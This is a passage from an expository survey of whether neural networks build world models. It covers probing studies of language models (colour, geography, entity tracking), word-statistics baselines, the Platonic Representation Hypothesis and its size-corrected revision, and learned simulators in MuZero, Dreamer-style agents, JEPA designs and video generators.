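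Experiments on factual questions show a similar gap. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studies transformers that had learned to combine two facts, such as a book's author and that author's birthplace. After fine-tuning on new facts, they could often use a new fact in the first step. When the second step required a new fact, they found the right intermediate answer but failed to complete the inference. Fixing this took either a long period of further training or much more data. The transformers had thus learned a working mechanism that only partly applied to new facts, though a critic could fairly reply that a mechanism tied to its training facts is itself a rather limited model.

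Failure to transfer matters to anyone who hopes to reuse a network. If a network's model of the planets can't help with a new question about them, it lacks the main advantage a general world model should have over a collection of shortcuts, even if a probe can find it. But the failure is much weaker evidence about what the network uses for its original task.

Running the inductive bias probe on the random-walk taxi network could separate the two questions, because interventions have already shown that the intersection encoded in that network affects its predictions. If copies of the network failed to learn rules that depend only on the intersection, the probe would have missed a model that the network uses. If they learned such rules easily, the low scores in Othello and orbital mechanics would be stronger evidence that those networks have no comparable model.

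## Does a model trained only on text represent the world or only the text?

Othello boards, street maps and orbits follow known rules, so researchers can check a network against them. Language models learn from text about almost everything, and much of that text is vague, incomplete or false. A model trained only on text might have internal states that represent coconuts, or only states that represent the word "coconut".

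In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text represents only the text. They used a thought experiment, which Williams retells. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it notices which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the cable and starts answering A with the kind of replies B would have written. But the octopus has no experience of coconuts, and nothing connects A's signal for them to actual coconuts. Bender and Koller conclude that such a model can likewise learn the form of language but not its meaning.

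Their argument is about understanding language, and Williams applies it to internal representations. It is strongest if a state can represent coconuts only if it has a causal or informational link to them. A text model does have an indirect link, since its states vary with the word "coconut" and people use the word partly because of coconuts. But the link is loose, because people also write about absent, past and imaginary things. Some philosophers therefore appeal to structure, since a model might represent things it has never encountered by using a match between their structure and its own.

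### Colours, places and dates

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues looked for such a match in colour in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). They took the 18 most common names from a survey in which 51 people had named 330 colour samples, and placed them in a three-dimensional space whose axes run from light to dark, red to green, and blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in this space reflects how different they look to people. They then recorded the activations of three language models, including BERT, for each name in sentences such as "the skirt is red".

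Their first test checked whether colours that are close in the colour space also have similar activations. The 18 names form 153 pairs. The researchers compared these pairs two at a time, such as red with orange against red with blue, to see whether the pair that was more alike in the colour space was also more alike in the activations. Kendall's τ is the share of comparisons on which the colour space and the activations agree, minus the share on which they disagree. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means agreement on about 62 percent of the comparisons. This modest match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours.

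The second test fitted a linear map from the activations to the colour space. For BERT, this map explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than a control with shuffled colours. This is weaker evidence than the first test, because the researchers represented each colour sample by averaging the activations for the names people had given it. Samples that people call green could therefore appear in both the training and test data, and the map could learn where green belongs whatever BERT's activations for "green" looked like. Even if arbitrary numbers replaced the activations for the 18 names, the map would probably do well.

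Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2 models. They gave the models the names of nearly 40,000 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of its name. They also trained probes to predict the coordinates of places within the United States and New York City, and the dates of historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines. The table gives the probes' R² on names they were not trained on, for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

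| Names | R² |
|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 |
| Art and entertainment | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 0.746 |

A probe could produce a good map even if the model doesn't contain one. Suppose the model only records which country each place is in. The probe can learn one set of coordinates for "in France" and another for "in Chile", and will put every place near the centre of its country. The geography would come from the probe's training labels.

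To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the target's true location than the target's own prediction was, so guessing gives 0.5. The average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had seen no places in that country, which is still far better than chance. The probe tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model itself encodes location, since the model might instead encode membership of regions that cross national borders. For historical figures, leaving out a century hardly changed the error (0.115 and 0.119).

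### Following an object through a story

Facts about Los Angeles appear in many texts, but a new story can put a key anywhere. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) generated short stories about people tidying their rooms. In one, Sophia puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, moves the key to a box and then moves the photo to a bag. The hardest stories had four objects and four containers.

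In the main test, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to two continuations, one in which the character takes the object out of the right container and one in which the character takes it out of a wrong one. People had 40 seconds to read each story and chose correctly 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy in the Pythia family of models rose from 53.5 percent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 percent at 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Earlier studies, which used lists of numbered boxes, had found reliable tracking only in models with at least 7 billion parameters and extensive training on computer code.

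Models might guess the answer from knowing which objects usually go in which containers. To rule this out, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects' names with invented words, such as "kel" for "key", or with the names of absurd objects, such as "volcano". Accuracy changed by no more than 3 percentage points.

The result for small models is still weaker than it looks. In several of the published examples, the wrong continuation takes the object out of a container that the story never mentioned. A model could reject that continuation only because it gives higher probability to words that have already appeared, and renaming the objects doesn't remove this cue. The evidence for larger models is better because Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which have about 70 billion parameters, also named the right container nearly every time when they had to generate the answer themselves.

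Entity tracking shows that these models record more than which words tend to occur together. A model that follows a kel, an imaginary object, from the basket to the box represents what happens in the story, and it would do the same if the story were true. The octopus could perhaps track objects in a story too.

### Patterns that are already in the words

The colour and map results have a simpler alternative explanation. People mention neighbouring towns together more often than distant ones, and they use similar words around "red" and "orange". A model that learned these patterns would have activations that match geography and colour, even if it modelled nothing beyond the text.

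Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how strongly two words go together:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) P(b)) ]

Here P(a) is the fraction of sentences that contain the word a, and P(a, b) is the fraction that contain both a and b. Suppose three towns lie in a row and each appears in 100 out of 1,000 sentences. If the mentions were unrelated, any two towns would appear together in about 10 sentences. Suppose neighbours actually appear together in 40, and the two end towns in 10. The PMI is then log₂ 4 = 2 for neighbours and log₂ 1 = 0 for the end towns. Only the middle town has a PMI of 2 with both of the others, so word counts are enough to identify it.

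Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the input provides it, and they use word counts as a baseline. Tables of these counts already contain a rough linear model of relations such as country and capital. Simple projections of the tables perform almost as well as GloVe, a well-known method for turning words into lists of numbers. The comparison is only meaningful for projections that use the few dimensions in which the counts vary most, because a full table has so many columns that some weighted sum of them would fit almost any map. Li and colleagues apply this reasoning to Gurnee and Tegmark's results and conclude that more work is needed to show that the models learned their maps.

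The baseline needs careful interpretation. The input to Gurnee and Tegmark's models was a name, with no coordinates or table of counts, so the models must have learned the geography in training and stored it in their weights. It is unclear whether they did anything more sophisticated than counting.

Abdou and colleagues ran this kind of baseline for colour. The table compares two language models with fastText's fixed word vectors and with PMI counts for words up to three places apart.

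| Source of the numbers | Similarity test (τ) | Linear map (gain over shuffled colours) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| BERT, average of layers | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ELECTRA, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| ELECTRA, average of layers | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| PMI counts | 0.17 | 0.71 |

Abdou and colleagues conclude that large language models capture colour markedly better than simple counts, but the similarity test gives limited support for this. BERT's best layer barely beats fastText, and its average layer does worse. Choosing the best of many layers also favours a deep network, because one layer may score well by luck. Larger versions of BERT matched the colour space better than smaller ones, so the language models may capture something that word statistics miss, but those statistics seem to account for most of the pattern.

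To separate the two explanations, we need cases where they make different predictions. Suppose two towns lie ten kilometres apart on either side of a closed border, and texts rarely mention them together, while two distant capitals appear together in the news every day. If the capitals are closer together than the towns in a model's activations, the activations reflect how often texts mention the places together. If the towns are closer, and the same probe cannot recover this from word counts, the model must have done more than count pairs. It might have combined separate sentences that locate each town near the same river.

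Even this result would leave some doubt, because text contains subtler patterns than pairs of words. A critic could always propose a pattern that, like the tallies in the corridor, happens to match the map. We would also have to find out which pattern the model uses.

### When Poland's capital moves

Williams argues that whether a model represents the world or only the text depends on its task, since a match between its internal structure and what it represents counts as exploited only if it helps the model succeed. The main example is a mechanism reported by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in 2024, in which some language models get from a country's name to its capital by adding a particular vector to their activations. When the researchers extracted the vector from a question about Poland and added it while the model was processing "China", the model moved towards "Beijing". The method often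 raised the right capital's rank without making it the top answer, and it had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

The mechanism a model uses to name a country's capital might match the real relation between countries and capitals, or only the habit of writing their names together. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. For a while, few people hear the news, and most still write that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw".

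Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw, and a language model still names Warsaw as the capital. If the model was only pretrained to predict text, its answer is still a success, because "Warsaw" remains the most likely next word. If developers also trained it on feedback from people who preferred true answers, the same answer is now a failure. Nothing inside either model changed when the capital moved, but only the second model fails at the task it was trained for, which gives us a reason to say that it misrepresents Poland.

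It is less clear that feedback training makes truth the standard. As in the story about bulls, raters reward answers they believe, so the model's task might be to match their beliefs. On that reading, "Warsaw" still counts as a success until the raters hear the news. Williams's case would be stronger if raters looked up each answer, because their judgements would then follow the facts more closely.

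Tying content to a system's history also has the odd consequence that two systems can behave identically but differ in content. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recall Donald Davidson's story in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a person. The copy behaves just like the original but has no past. Shea accepts that its internal states would have no settled content at first and would acquire it as the copy learned from feedback. The same would be true of a language model whose weights came from a random number generator, even if it answered every question correctly.

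Knowing the task doesn't tell us how the model performs it. A model with only pretraining might represent countries' real capitals as a step towards predicting text. For example, to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it could start with the true capital and then adjust its answer. Alternatively, it might rely entirely on which names appear together in text.

Williams's test for rival contents could help here if we apply it to countries whose capital is not the city most often mentioned with them. Texts may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. We would shift the model's activations towards the real capitals, then separately towards the cities most often mentioned, and compare how much each shift improves performance. A model with only pretraining performs better when it gives higher probability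 to the words that actually follow, and a model trained on feedback performs better when it gives more true answers. If the model relies on the real relation between countries and capitals, the shift towards the real capitals should help more in at least one layer.

Chen and colleagues carried out part of this test in 2023, as Williams reports. They used a probe to find the directions that encode latitude and longitude in two language models, then moved the activations along them. Moving a city's activation away from its true coordinates made the models significantly worse at naming its country, while moving it closer helped slightly. This suggests that the models use the spatial information. But the researchers didn't compare these shifts with a shift towards the word statistics, and they scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had only been pretrained.

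Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more confident that language models represent the world. They argue that the models meet the main conditions in several theories of representation, including carrying information, affecting behaviour, matching the structure of what is represented, and having a history of selection, which they think training provides. Their case study for the first two conditions is the Othello network. But the moves in Othello determine the board, so a list of moves can't be wrong about the board in the way that a text about Poland can be wrong about Poland.

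### Cameras, robots and tools

The octopus would be in a different position if it could reach the beach. SayCan, a robot system that Williams mentions, uses a language model to divide requests such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" into steps like finding a sponge and picking it up. If the sponge isn't where the robot looks for it, the robot fails, regardless of what people have written about sponges. Similarly, if Poland's capital has moved, an assistant that still relies on "Warsaw" when it books a train to the capital for a government meeting will send its user to the wrong city.

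But a model can use a tool without learning from its results. If developers connect a trained model to a camera, its inputs carry information about the things in front of the camera, but its weights still reflect its earlier training. On Williams's account, the standard of success would change once training rewarded outcomes such as cleaning up the spill. Many tools also return more text, so a search engine will correct the model about Kraków only if someone has written about the move.

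Adding images to training may also change a model less than expected. In preliminary experiments, Abdou and colleagues tested two models trained on text with images or video, and found no major difference from the text-only models in how they arranged colours.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The strongest empirical case for the mirror view starts from this similarity between models trained on different kinds of data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, images and texts are different shadows of the same events, and models should recover the same reality behind both as they grow and learn more tasks.

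To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues use pictures with captions. For each pair i, they find the k pictures whose activations are closest to those of picture i, and call this set S(i). They then find the k captions closest to caption i in the language model, and call this set T(i). The score is the average overlap over all n pairs:

m = (1/n) Σᵢ |S(i) ∩ T(i)| ÷ k

Suppose k is 2 and picture i shows a beagle. If the vision model's nearest pictures show a poodle and a wolf, and the language model's nearest captions describe the same poodle and a cat, the models share one of two neighbors, so the overlap is 0.5.

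Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with each other on the same pictures. Models that performed well on more of 19 image-classification tasks were more similar to each other. They then compared vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, with k = 10. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models, and better vision models agreed more with the language models.

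The highest score was about 0.16, so the models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. This is far above the 10/1023, or about 0.01, that two unrelated sets of activations would score in a single comparison. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

Their theoretical argument relies on the same PMI that supports the explanation from word statistics. Some training methods teach a network to distinguish items that occur close together from items paired at random. Under ideal conditions, such a network learns activations f(a) and f(b) with

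f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

where c is a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching descriptions do. A vision model and a language model would then learn the same similarities.

So Huh and colleagues can accept that language models inherit their structure from word statistics, and reply that those statistics are also statistics of the world. But this holds only to the extent that texts mention things together as often as they occur together in the world, and the towns on the closed border show how it can fail. Many ideas also can't be shown in a picture. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", and accept that models can't converge fully if their data contain different information. The language models' agreement with the vision models increased when the captions were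 more detailed, as this would predict.

Even in the ideal case, the shared model records only how often pairs of events occur together, which is much less than a complete copy of reality. It doesn't specify what causes what, as with the lamp and the buzzer that always come on together.

The expected convergence also depends on usefulness. Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broader training should narrow the range of representations a model can settle on. Value equivalence is similar, since a model that must work for more policies and functions can leave out less. On this argument, a general-purpose model copies reality more faithfully because it has to be useful for more tasks. Huh and colleagues accept that a system built for one purpose might do better with a shortcut that doesn't reflect reality.

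### What remains after correcting for model size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can seem more alike without being more alike, because of their width and depth. Wider models have more numbers in each activation. When that count rises relative to the number of examples, measures that compare all the similarities in a dataset at once give higher scores even to unrelated activations. Deeper models have more chances to score well by luck, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match.

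To correct for both, they shuffled the pairs so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and found the threshold s₀ that the shuffled data exceed at most 5 percent of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

s′ = max( (s − s₀) ÷ (1 − s₀), 0 )

where s is the original score. A perfect match still scores 1, while anything at or below the threshold scores 0. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its agreement with vision models.

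| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centered kernel alignment | All similarities between items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The overall shape of the activations | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | Which items are closest to each other | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

More capable models still agree more on which items are neighbours, but they do not agree on how far apart those neighbours are, and the evidence that they agree more on overall structure mostly disappears. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The models seem to share something like the London Underground map, which shows connections but not distances. This is much less agreement than we would expect if they shared a model of reality.

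Huh and colleagues chose the neighbour measure partly because centered kernel alignment had shown only a very weak trend in their early tests. They also doubted that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, matters much. Ignoring such similarities is reasonable for many uses, but it makes the measure a poor test of a claim about the whole structure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds a link between performance and similarity only with the neighbour measure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank criteria for agreement by strength. The Platonic hypothesis requires the strongest agreement in their ranking, but its evidence comes from one of the weakest criteria.

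### Agreement about what?

Even complete agreement between models wouldn't show that they are right about the world. If Poland moved its capital, two models that still answered "Warsaw" would agree perfectly, and both would be out of date. Landau and Keren argue that comparing activations can't determine what they represent, because the comparison leaves Fodor's disjunction problem unsolved. The comparison also doesn't show what the activations do in either model. Landau and Keren think the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

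*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that text and image models align, but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that the probability distribution over events isn't itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This objection seems easier to answer than Landau and Keren's. Huh and colleagues can reply that models converge on a representation of that distribution, for which they propose activations that reproduce pointwise mutual information (PMI). They would still have to show that real models converge on it.

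Shared training data could explain some of the agreement. Gröger and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2025 study by Raugel and colleagues, that attributes convergence to shared factors such as data, scale and training objectives. Their own correction, which shuffles the captions, doesn't separate these causes. It tests whether two models agree more than unrelated models would, so models that agree because they were trained on the same data would pass.

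Huh and colleagues' results suggest that training data affects how similar models' representations are. The vision model CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, had representations closer to those of language models than the other vision models did, and the similarity fell after further training on image classification. The comparison among 78 vision models is also hard to interpret because some learned from photographs and others from synthetic images, so the more competent models may resemble each other partly because they learned from photographs. But vision models trained without paired text also resembled language models, so direct overlap in training data can't explain all of the similarity.

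A less direct kind of sharing is harder to rule out. People probably choose to photograph many of the same things they choose to write about. We could test this by training some vision models on footage from randomly placed cameras and others on the same amount of ordinary photography, then comparing both groups with language models trained on ordinary text, using the same test images. If the models trained on random footage agreed less with the language models, part of the convergence would reflect what interests people and not only how the world is.

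## What do systems built to simulate an environment keep track of?

Designers who build a predictive model into an agent choose what the model has to predict, which influences what information it keeps. They have mainly used three targets: the next observation, future rewards and values, and an abstract summary of the next observation.

### Three training signals

Suppose a camera films the corridor. Its pictures show the walker, a lamp that switches on and off at every moment, and a television showing random static. The walker earns a reward only for reaching cell 5.

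Ha and Schmidhuber used the first target, since their compressor had to keep enough information to redraw each video frame. The later Dreamer agents train the compressor and the predictor together, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). In the corridor, the redrawing target rewards a model for keeping anything that changes many pixels, including the lamp and the static. It gives little reward for keeping small things, however important they are. Suppose a black-and-white picture has 4,096 pixels and a ball covers four of them. If training minimises the squared error, leaving out the ball adds no more error than getting the brightness of every other pixel wrong by about 3 percent.

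An early comparison, *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019), used linear probes to read game variables, such as object positions, from networks trained in different ways and from an untrained network. For the game Pong, on a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.09 on the same kind of network as Ha and Schmidhuber's compressor, 0.17 on the untrained network, 0.70 on a network that predicted pixels, and 0.81 on one that learned to recognise which frames occur close together in time.

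MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and Atari games, uses the second target. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe its three parts. One network turns the current observation into a list of numbers. Another takes this list and an action, and produces a reward and the next list. The third estimates from any list how likely the program is to choose each move and how much reward will follow. Training runs the model for several steps along a recorded game and minimises

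Σₖ [ ℓ(πₖ, pₖ) + ℓ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓ(uₖ, rₖ) ]

Here pₖ, vₖ and rₖ are the predicted policy, value and reward at step k. Their targets are πₖ, the move probabilities that the program's search produced; zₖ, an estimate of the value based on the rewards that followed; and uₖ, the actual reward. The function ℓ measures the error between each prediction and its target. No term compares the lists with the pictures, so in the corridor MuZero could drop both the lamp and the static. Training on this loss is close to training for value equivalence.

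Yann LeCun proposed the third target in 2022 as part of his joint-embedding predictive architecture, which Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) present in their survey of world models as an alternative to purely generative designs. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor uses the current list and the action to predict the next list. The error is the distance between the predicted list and the encoder's list for the next observation, so the model never has to generate a picture. The encoder does better if it leaves out the static, because the static is unpredictable. It may keep the lamp, which is perfectly predictable, even though the lamp is useless for reaching cell 5. An encoder that gave the same list for every picture would make prediction trivial, so designers have to prevent this, for example by using a trained encoder that they keep fixed.

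### MuZero's model away from its own policy

A model that is only required to predict values accurately may do so only for familiar behaviour. Jinke He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with those from the real environment.

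The models' predictions for the agent's own policy were almost exact a few steps ahead, but the errors grew with the number of steps. The models were therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data. The errors were larger for action sequences the agent would rarely choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies the same agents learned later.

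MuZero's learned model is most accurate for the moves its policy already prefers, which limits how much planning can improve that policy. Jinke He and colleagues tested the model with a search that treated all actions equally and estimated values by simulated random play. This search worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in the other two environments. MuZero's usual search instead favours the moves its policy prefers.

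Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder that turns MuZero's lists of numbers back into pictures. They trained the model to make this possible, so we can't tell from the study how much of the picture an ordinary MuZero would keep, although the change barely affected how well the program played. In the board games Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for a few moves ahead and blurry after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects blurred sooner.

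Gomoku ends when a player gets five stones in a row. MuZero's search sometimes placed stones on occupied points, or continued after Black had won until White had five in a row too. But the predicted values still favoured the real winner and stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. These errors make the model badly wrong about the rules if it is judged as a copy of the game, but they hardly matter if it is judged as a predictive tool, because the search still finds which first move leads to a win.

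Planning can also average out errors. The search scores a move by the mean value of many simulated positions, and in Go the overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. This has limits, since play in Breakout and Ms. Pacman got worse when the search grew to thousands of simulations.

### Strong agents with poor simulators

If a model is a good simulator, an agent should be able to learn inside it and then succeed in the real environment. Ha and Schmidhuber tried this with a game in which the player dodges fireballs. Their model didn't track the number of monsters correctly, and the agent learned to exploit the model's faults. In some runs, it moved in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish.

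To make such tricks harder, they raised the model's "temperature", which makes its predictions more random. The table gives the average number of steps the controller survived, out of a maximum of 2,100. An average above 750 in the real game counts as solving it.

| Temperature | Inside the model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
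| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller did almost perfectly inside the model, but in the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which survived 210 steps. At a temperature of 1.15, it solved the real game, although the model was still wrong about the monsters and more random than the game. A simulator can therefore be good enough for a simple task without being accurate.

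Later agents cycle through playing the real game, updating their world model and improving their policy inside it. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), Lu, Xia and colleagues trained five such agents, then froze each agent's final model and trained a new policy from scratch inside it.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
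| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the original agents were excellent players, but no new policy trained inside any of the models learned to win. When an independent policy controlled the paddle in the simulated games, balls vanished or changed direction without cause. The games looked consistent when the agents' own policies played, so these models too seem to work best near the behaviour they were trained with. Lu and colleagues repeated the test on a standard set of 26 Atari games with every agent except DIAMOND, and for each agent the new policies did worse in at least 22 games.

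One explanation is that the original agents never needed a good simulator, because fresh data from the real game kept correcting the model in the situations the policy reached. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the models earlier while the policies continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse but Simulus didn't, so the explanation accounts for only part of the gap. Lu and colleagues also trained each agent only once, and the benchmark allows little practice in the real game, so models with more data might do better.

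Lu and colleagues added a training penalty for errors in the part of the picture that contains the ball. In four of the five designs, this raised the scores of policies trained inside the frozen models by 5.8 to 12.0 points, though the best still averaged −1.0. This supports the idea that ordinary reconstruction gives the ball too little weight. The fifth, STORM, didn't improve, apparently because its main fault was responding wrongly to actions.

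### The right state and the wrong consequences

Probes can show whether such models at least represent the current state. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed DIAMOND and IRIS, two models that predict frames of Atari games. In Pong, linear probes recovered the ball's position with an R² of at least 0.95. In Breakout, the best layers gave an R² of 0.81 to 0.85 for the ball's horizontal position and 0.57 to 0.58 for its vertical position. The probes also read the paddle and the score almost perfectly, but they could do this from the raw pixels too, so the paddle and score results don't show that the models had learned anything.

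Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the probes' directions and found that larger pushes changed the predictions more. This is weak evidence that IRIS uses the encoded positions, because Zhang reports no comparison with random directions and measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved as intended.

Even a model that represents the state correctly can be wrong about what actions do to it. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested the two separately, mainly on Cheetah, a simulated running animal. The test has three steps:

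1. Train a probe to read the animal's speed from the activations for real frames, and check it on new frames.
2. From the same starting point, carry out different actions in the environment. Check that the probe can detect their effects on speed from the real frames at the end.
3. Let the model imagine the same actions for five steps, and compare the imagined effects with the real ones.

Vakalis applied it to two joint-embedding models, LeWorldModel and PreJEPA, and repeated it for LeWorldModel on Finger Spin, a task where the probe estimates how fast a hinge turns. The table gives R² values. In the last column, predicting that the actions make no difference would score 0.

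| Task and model | Current speed | Effects, read from real frames | Effects, as imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 versions) | passed the check | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

On Cheetah, LeWorldModel would have done far better if it had ignored the actions. Its activations as a whole moved in roughly the right direction, but the part that encodes speed moved in the wrong direction and 1.7 to 2.6 times too far. PreJEPA shrank the actions' effects almost to nothing. The probe was imprecise on Cheetah, detecting little of these effects even from real frames. It worked much better on Finger Spin, where two of the three versions got part of the effect right.

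Predicting rewards didn't prevent this kind of error. Vakalis also examined five sizes of TD-MPC2, a model whose training includes reward and value. The biggest was among the best at predicting reward, but it made the largest errors about the animal's movements, and the agent's score collapsed. In the same kind of test, which scores whole outcomes instead of the differences between actions, LeWorldModel's error was less than half of TD-MPC2's. Much of an outcome is probably the same whichever action the agent takes, so a model can predict outcomes fairly well and still be wrong about the difference an action makes. These comparisons cover one task and few models, so they don't show which training signal is better in general.

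### Does a correction last?

A simulator takes its own predictions as input, so if it keeps track of a state, correcting that state should also change its later predictions. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) tested this on DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM in three environments. Each model made four predictions on its own. During the fifth, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those it computes from the real observation. They then let it continue on its own for eight more steps and compared the result with an unmodified run that had the same actions and random noise.

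In one example, where STORM simulated a platform game called CoinRun, the replacement raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2 to 96.4 percent. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0 percent, compared with 61.3 percent in the run without the replacement. Averaged over the eight later steps, the replacement helped in all nine combinations of model and environment, but in six of them it helped less than it had at first.

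The models carry corrected information forward but often lose part of it. Because the method replaces many activations at once, it doesn't show which facts about the environment the models keep. Yao and colleagues also tried ten kinds of edit that don't require the real observation, including edits along directions found by probes. Most had little effect. Some were too small, and others pointed in the wrong direction.

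To find out where a correction is stored, researchers restored one part of the model to its original value after the edit. In DreamerV3, restoring the recurrent memory, a running summary that the network updates at every step, removed most of the edit's later effect. In DIAMOND, restoring the newest frame did the same. DIAMOND has no separate memory and predicts each frame from the last four, so it has no record of anything that has been out of view for longer than that, unless the remaining frames happen to contain a clue.

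### When the camera turns away

Video generators face the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away. By the time the camera turns back, the cat should be on the bed. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WRBench, a benchmark built from scenes like this, and uses it to test 23 models on 9,600 videos. The paper reports that the models tend to resume an event from where it was when the camera turned away.

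Only 2,073 videos could test whether an object was in the right state when it returned to view, because in most videos the object didn't leave and come back clearly enough to judge. Another AI model answered yes-or-no questions about the returning object's state, and the score was the average probability it gave to the right answer. Most of the 23 models tested scored between 0.55 and 0.70. Image quality didn't predict this score well, and models with more parameters didn't reliably score higher. In one model family, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.62 between the 1.3-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions.

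These scores don't show that the models lose track of an object because it is out of sight. WRBench also scores the object's state while it is visible, and 14 of the 23 models did worse on that than on the returning object. The two scores come from different sets of videos, so they aren't directly comparable, but many of the models clearly struggle even with events in full view. A better test would compare the same event with the camera fixed and with it turned away.

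In *Persistent Computational State*, Lin (2026) attributes part of the failure to keep track of an environment to the software that runs the models, which discards their internal state between requests. That loss could matter a great deal when someone explores a simulated world through a series of requests, but it wouldn't explain why a cat is in the wrong place within a clip generated from a single request.

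### Where current systems do better

MuZero's performance in board games is the clearest success among the learned models, since the decoded boards stayed accurate for several moves and deeper search improved play. Video models do better when they receive an external record of the scene. Gen3C, which builds a three-dimensional record from a source video, brought the object back clearly enough to judge in 73 percent of its clips. Models that received only a starting picture and a written prompt did so in at most 13 percent. But Gen3C scored 0.71 for objects that moved and 0.56 for objects that changed in place, for example by tipping over. Lu and colleagues point out that a record of where surfaces used to be can't include changes that happened off camera.

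Some newer systems store the state outside the video generator. *WorldRuler* (2026) keeps a list of objects and their states, updates it by explicit rules, and then makes the generated pictures match the list. A gate can stay open while the camera points elsewhere, because the record of the gate doesn't depend on the picture. Researchers can also check the stored state directly instead of training a probe to find it. But the system can track only what its rules cover, a weakness it shares with the hand-built models that Brooks abandoned in the 1980s.

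Language models may reduce this problem because they can write the rules. *Memento 3* (2026) describes an agent that learns Pong by writing a program that simulates the game, and rewrites the program when it doesn't match the real game. In one session, the agent twice revised its rule for how the ball bounces off the paddles after observing where the ball went.
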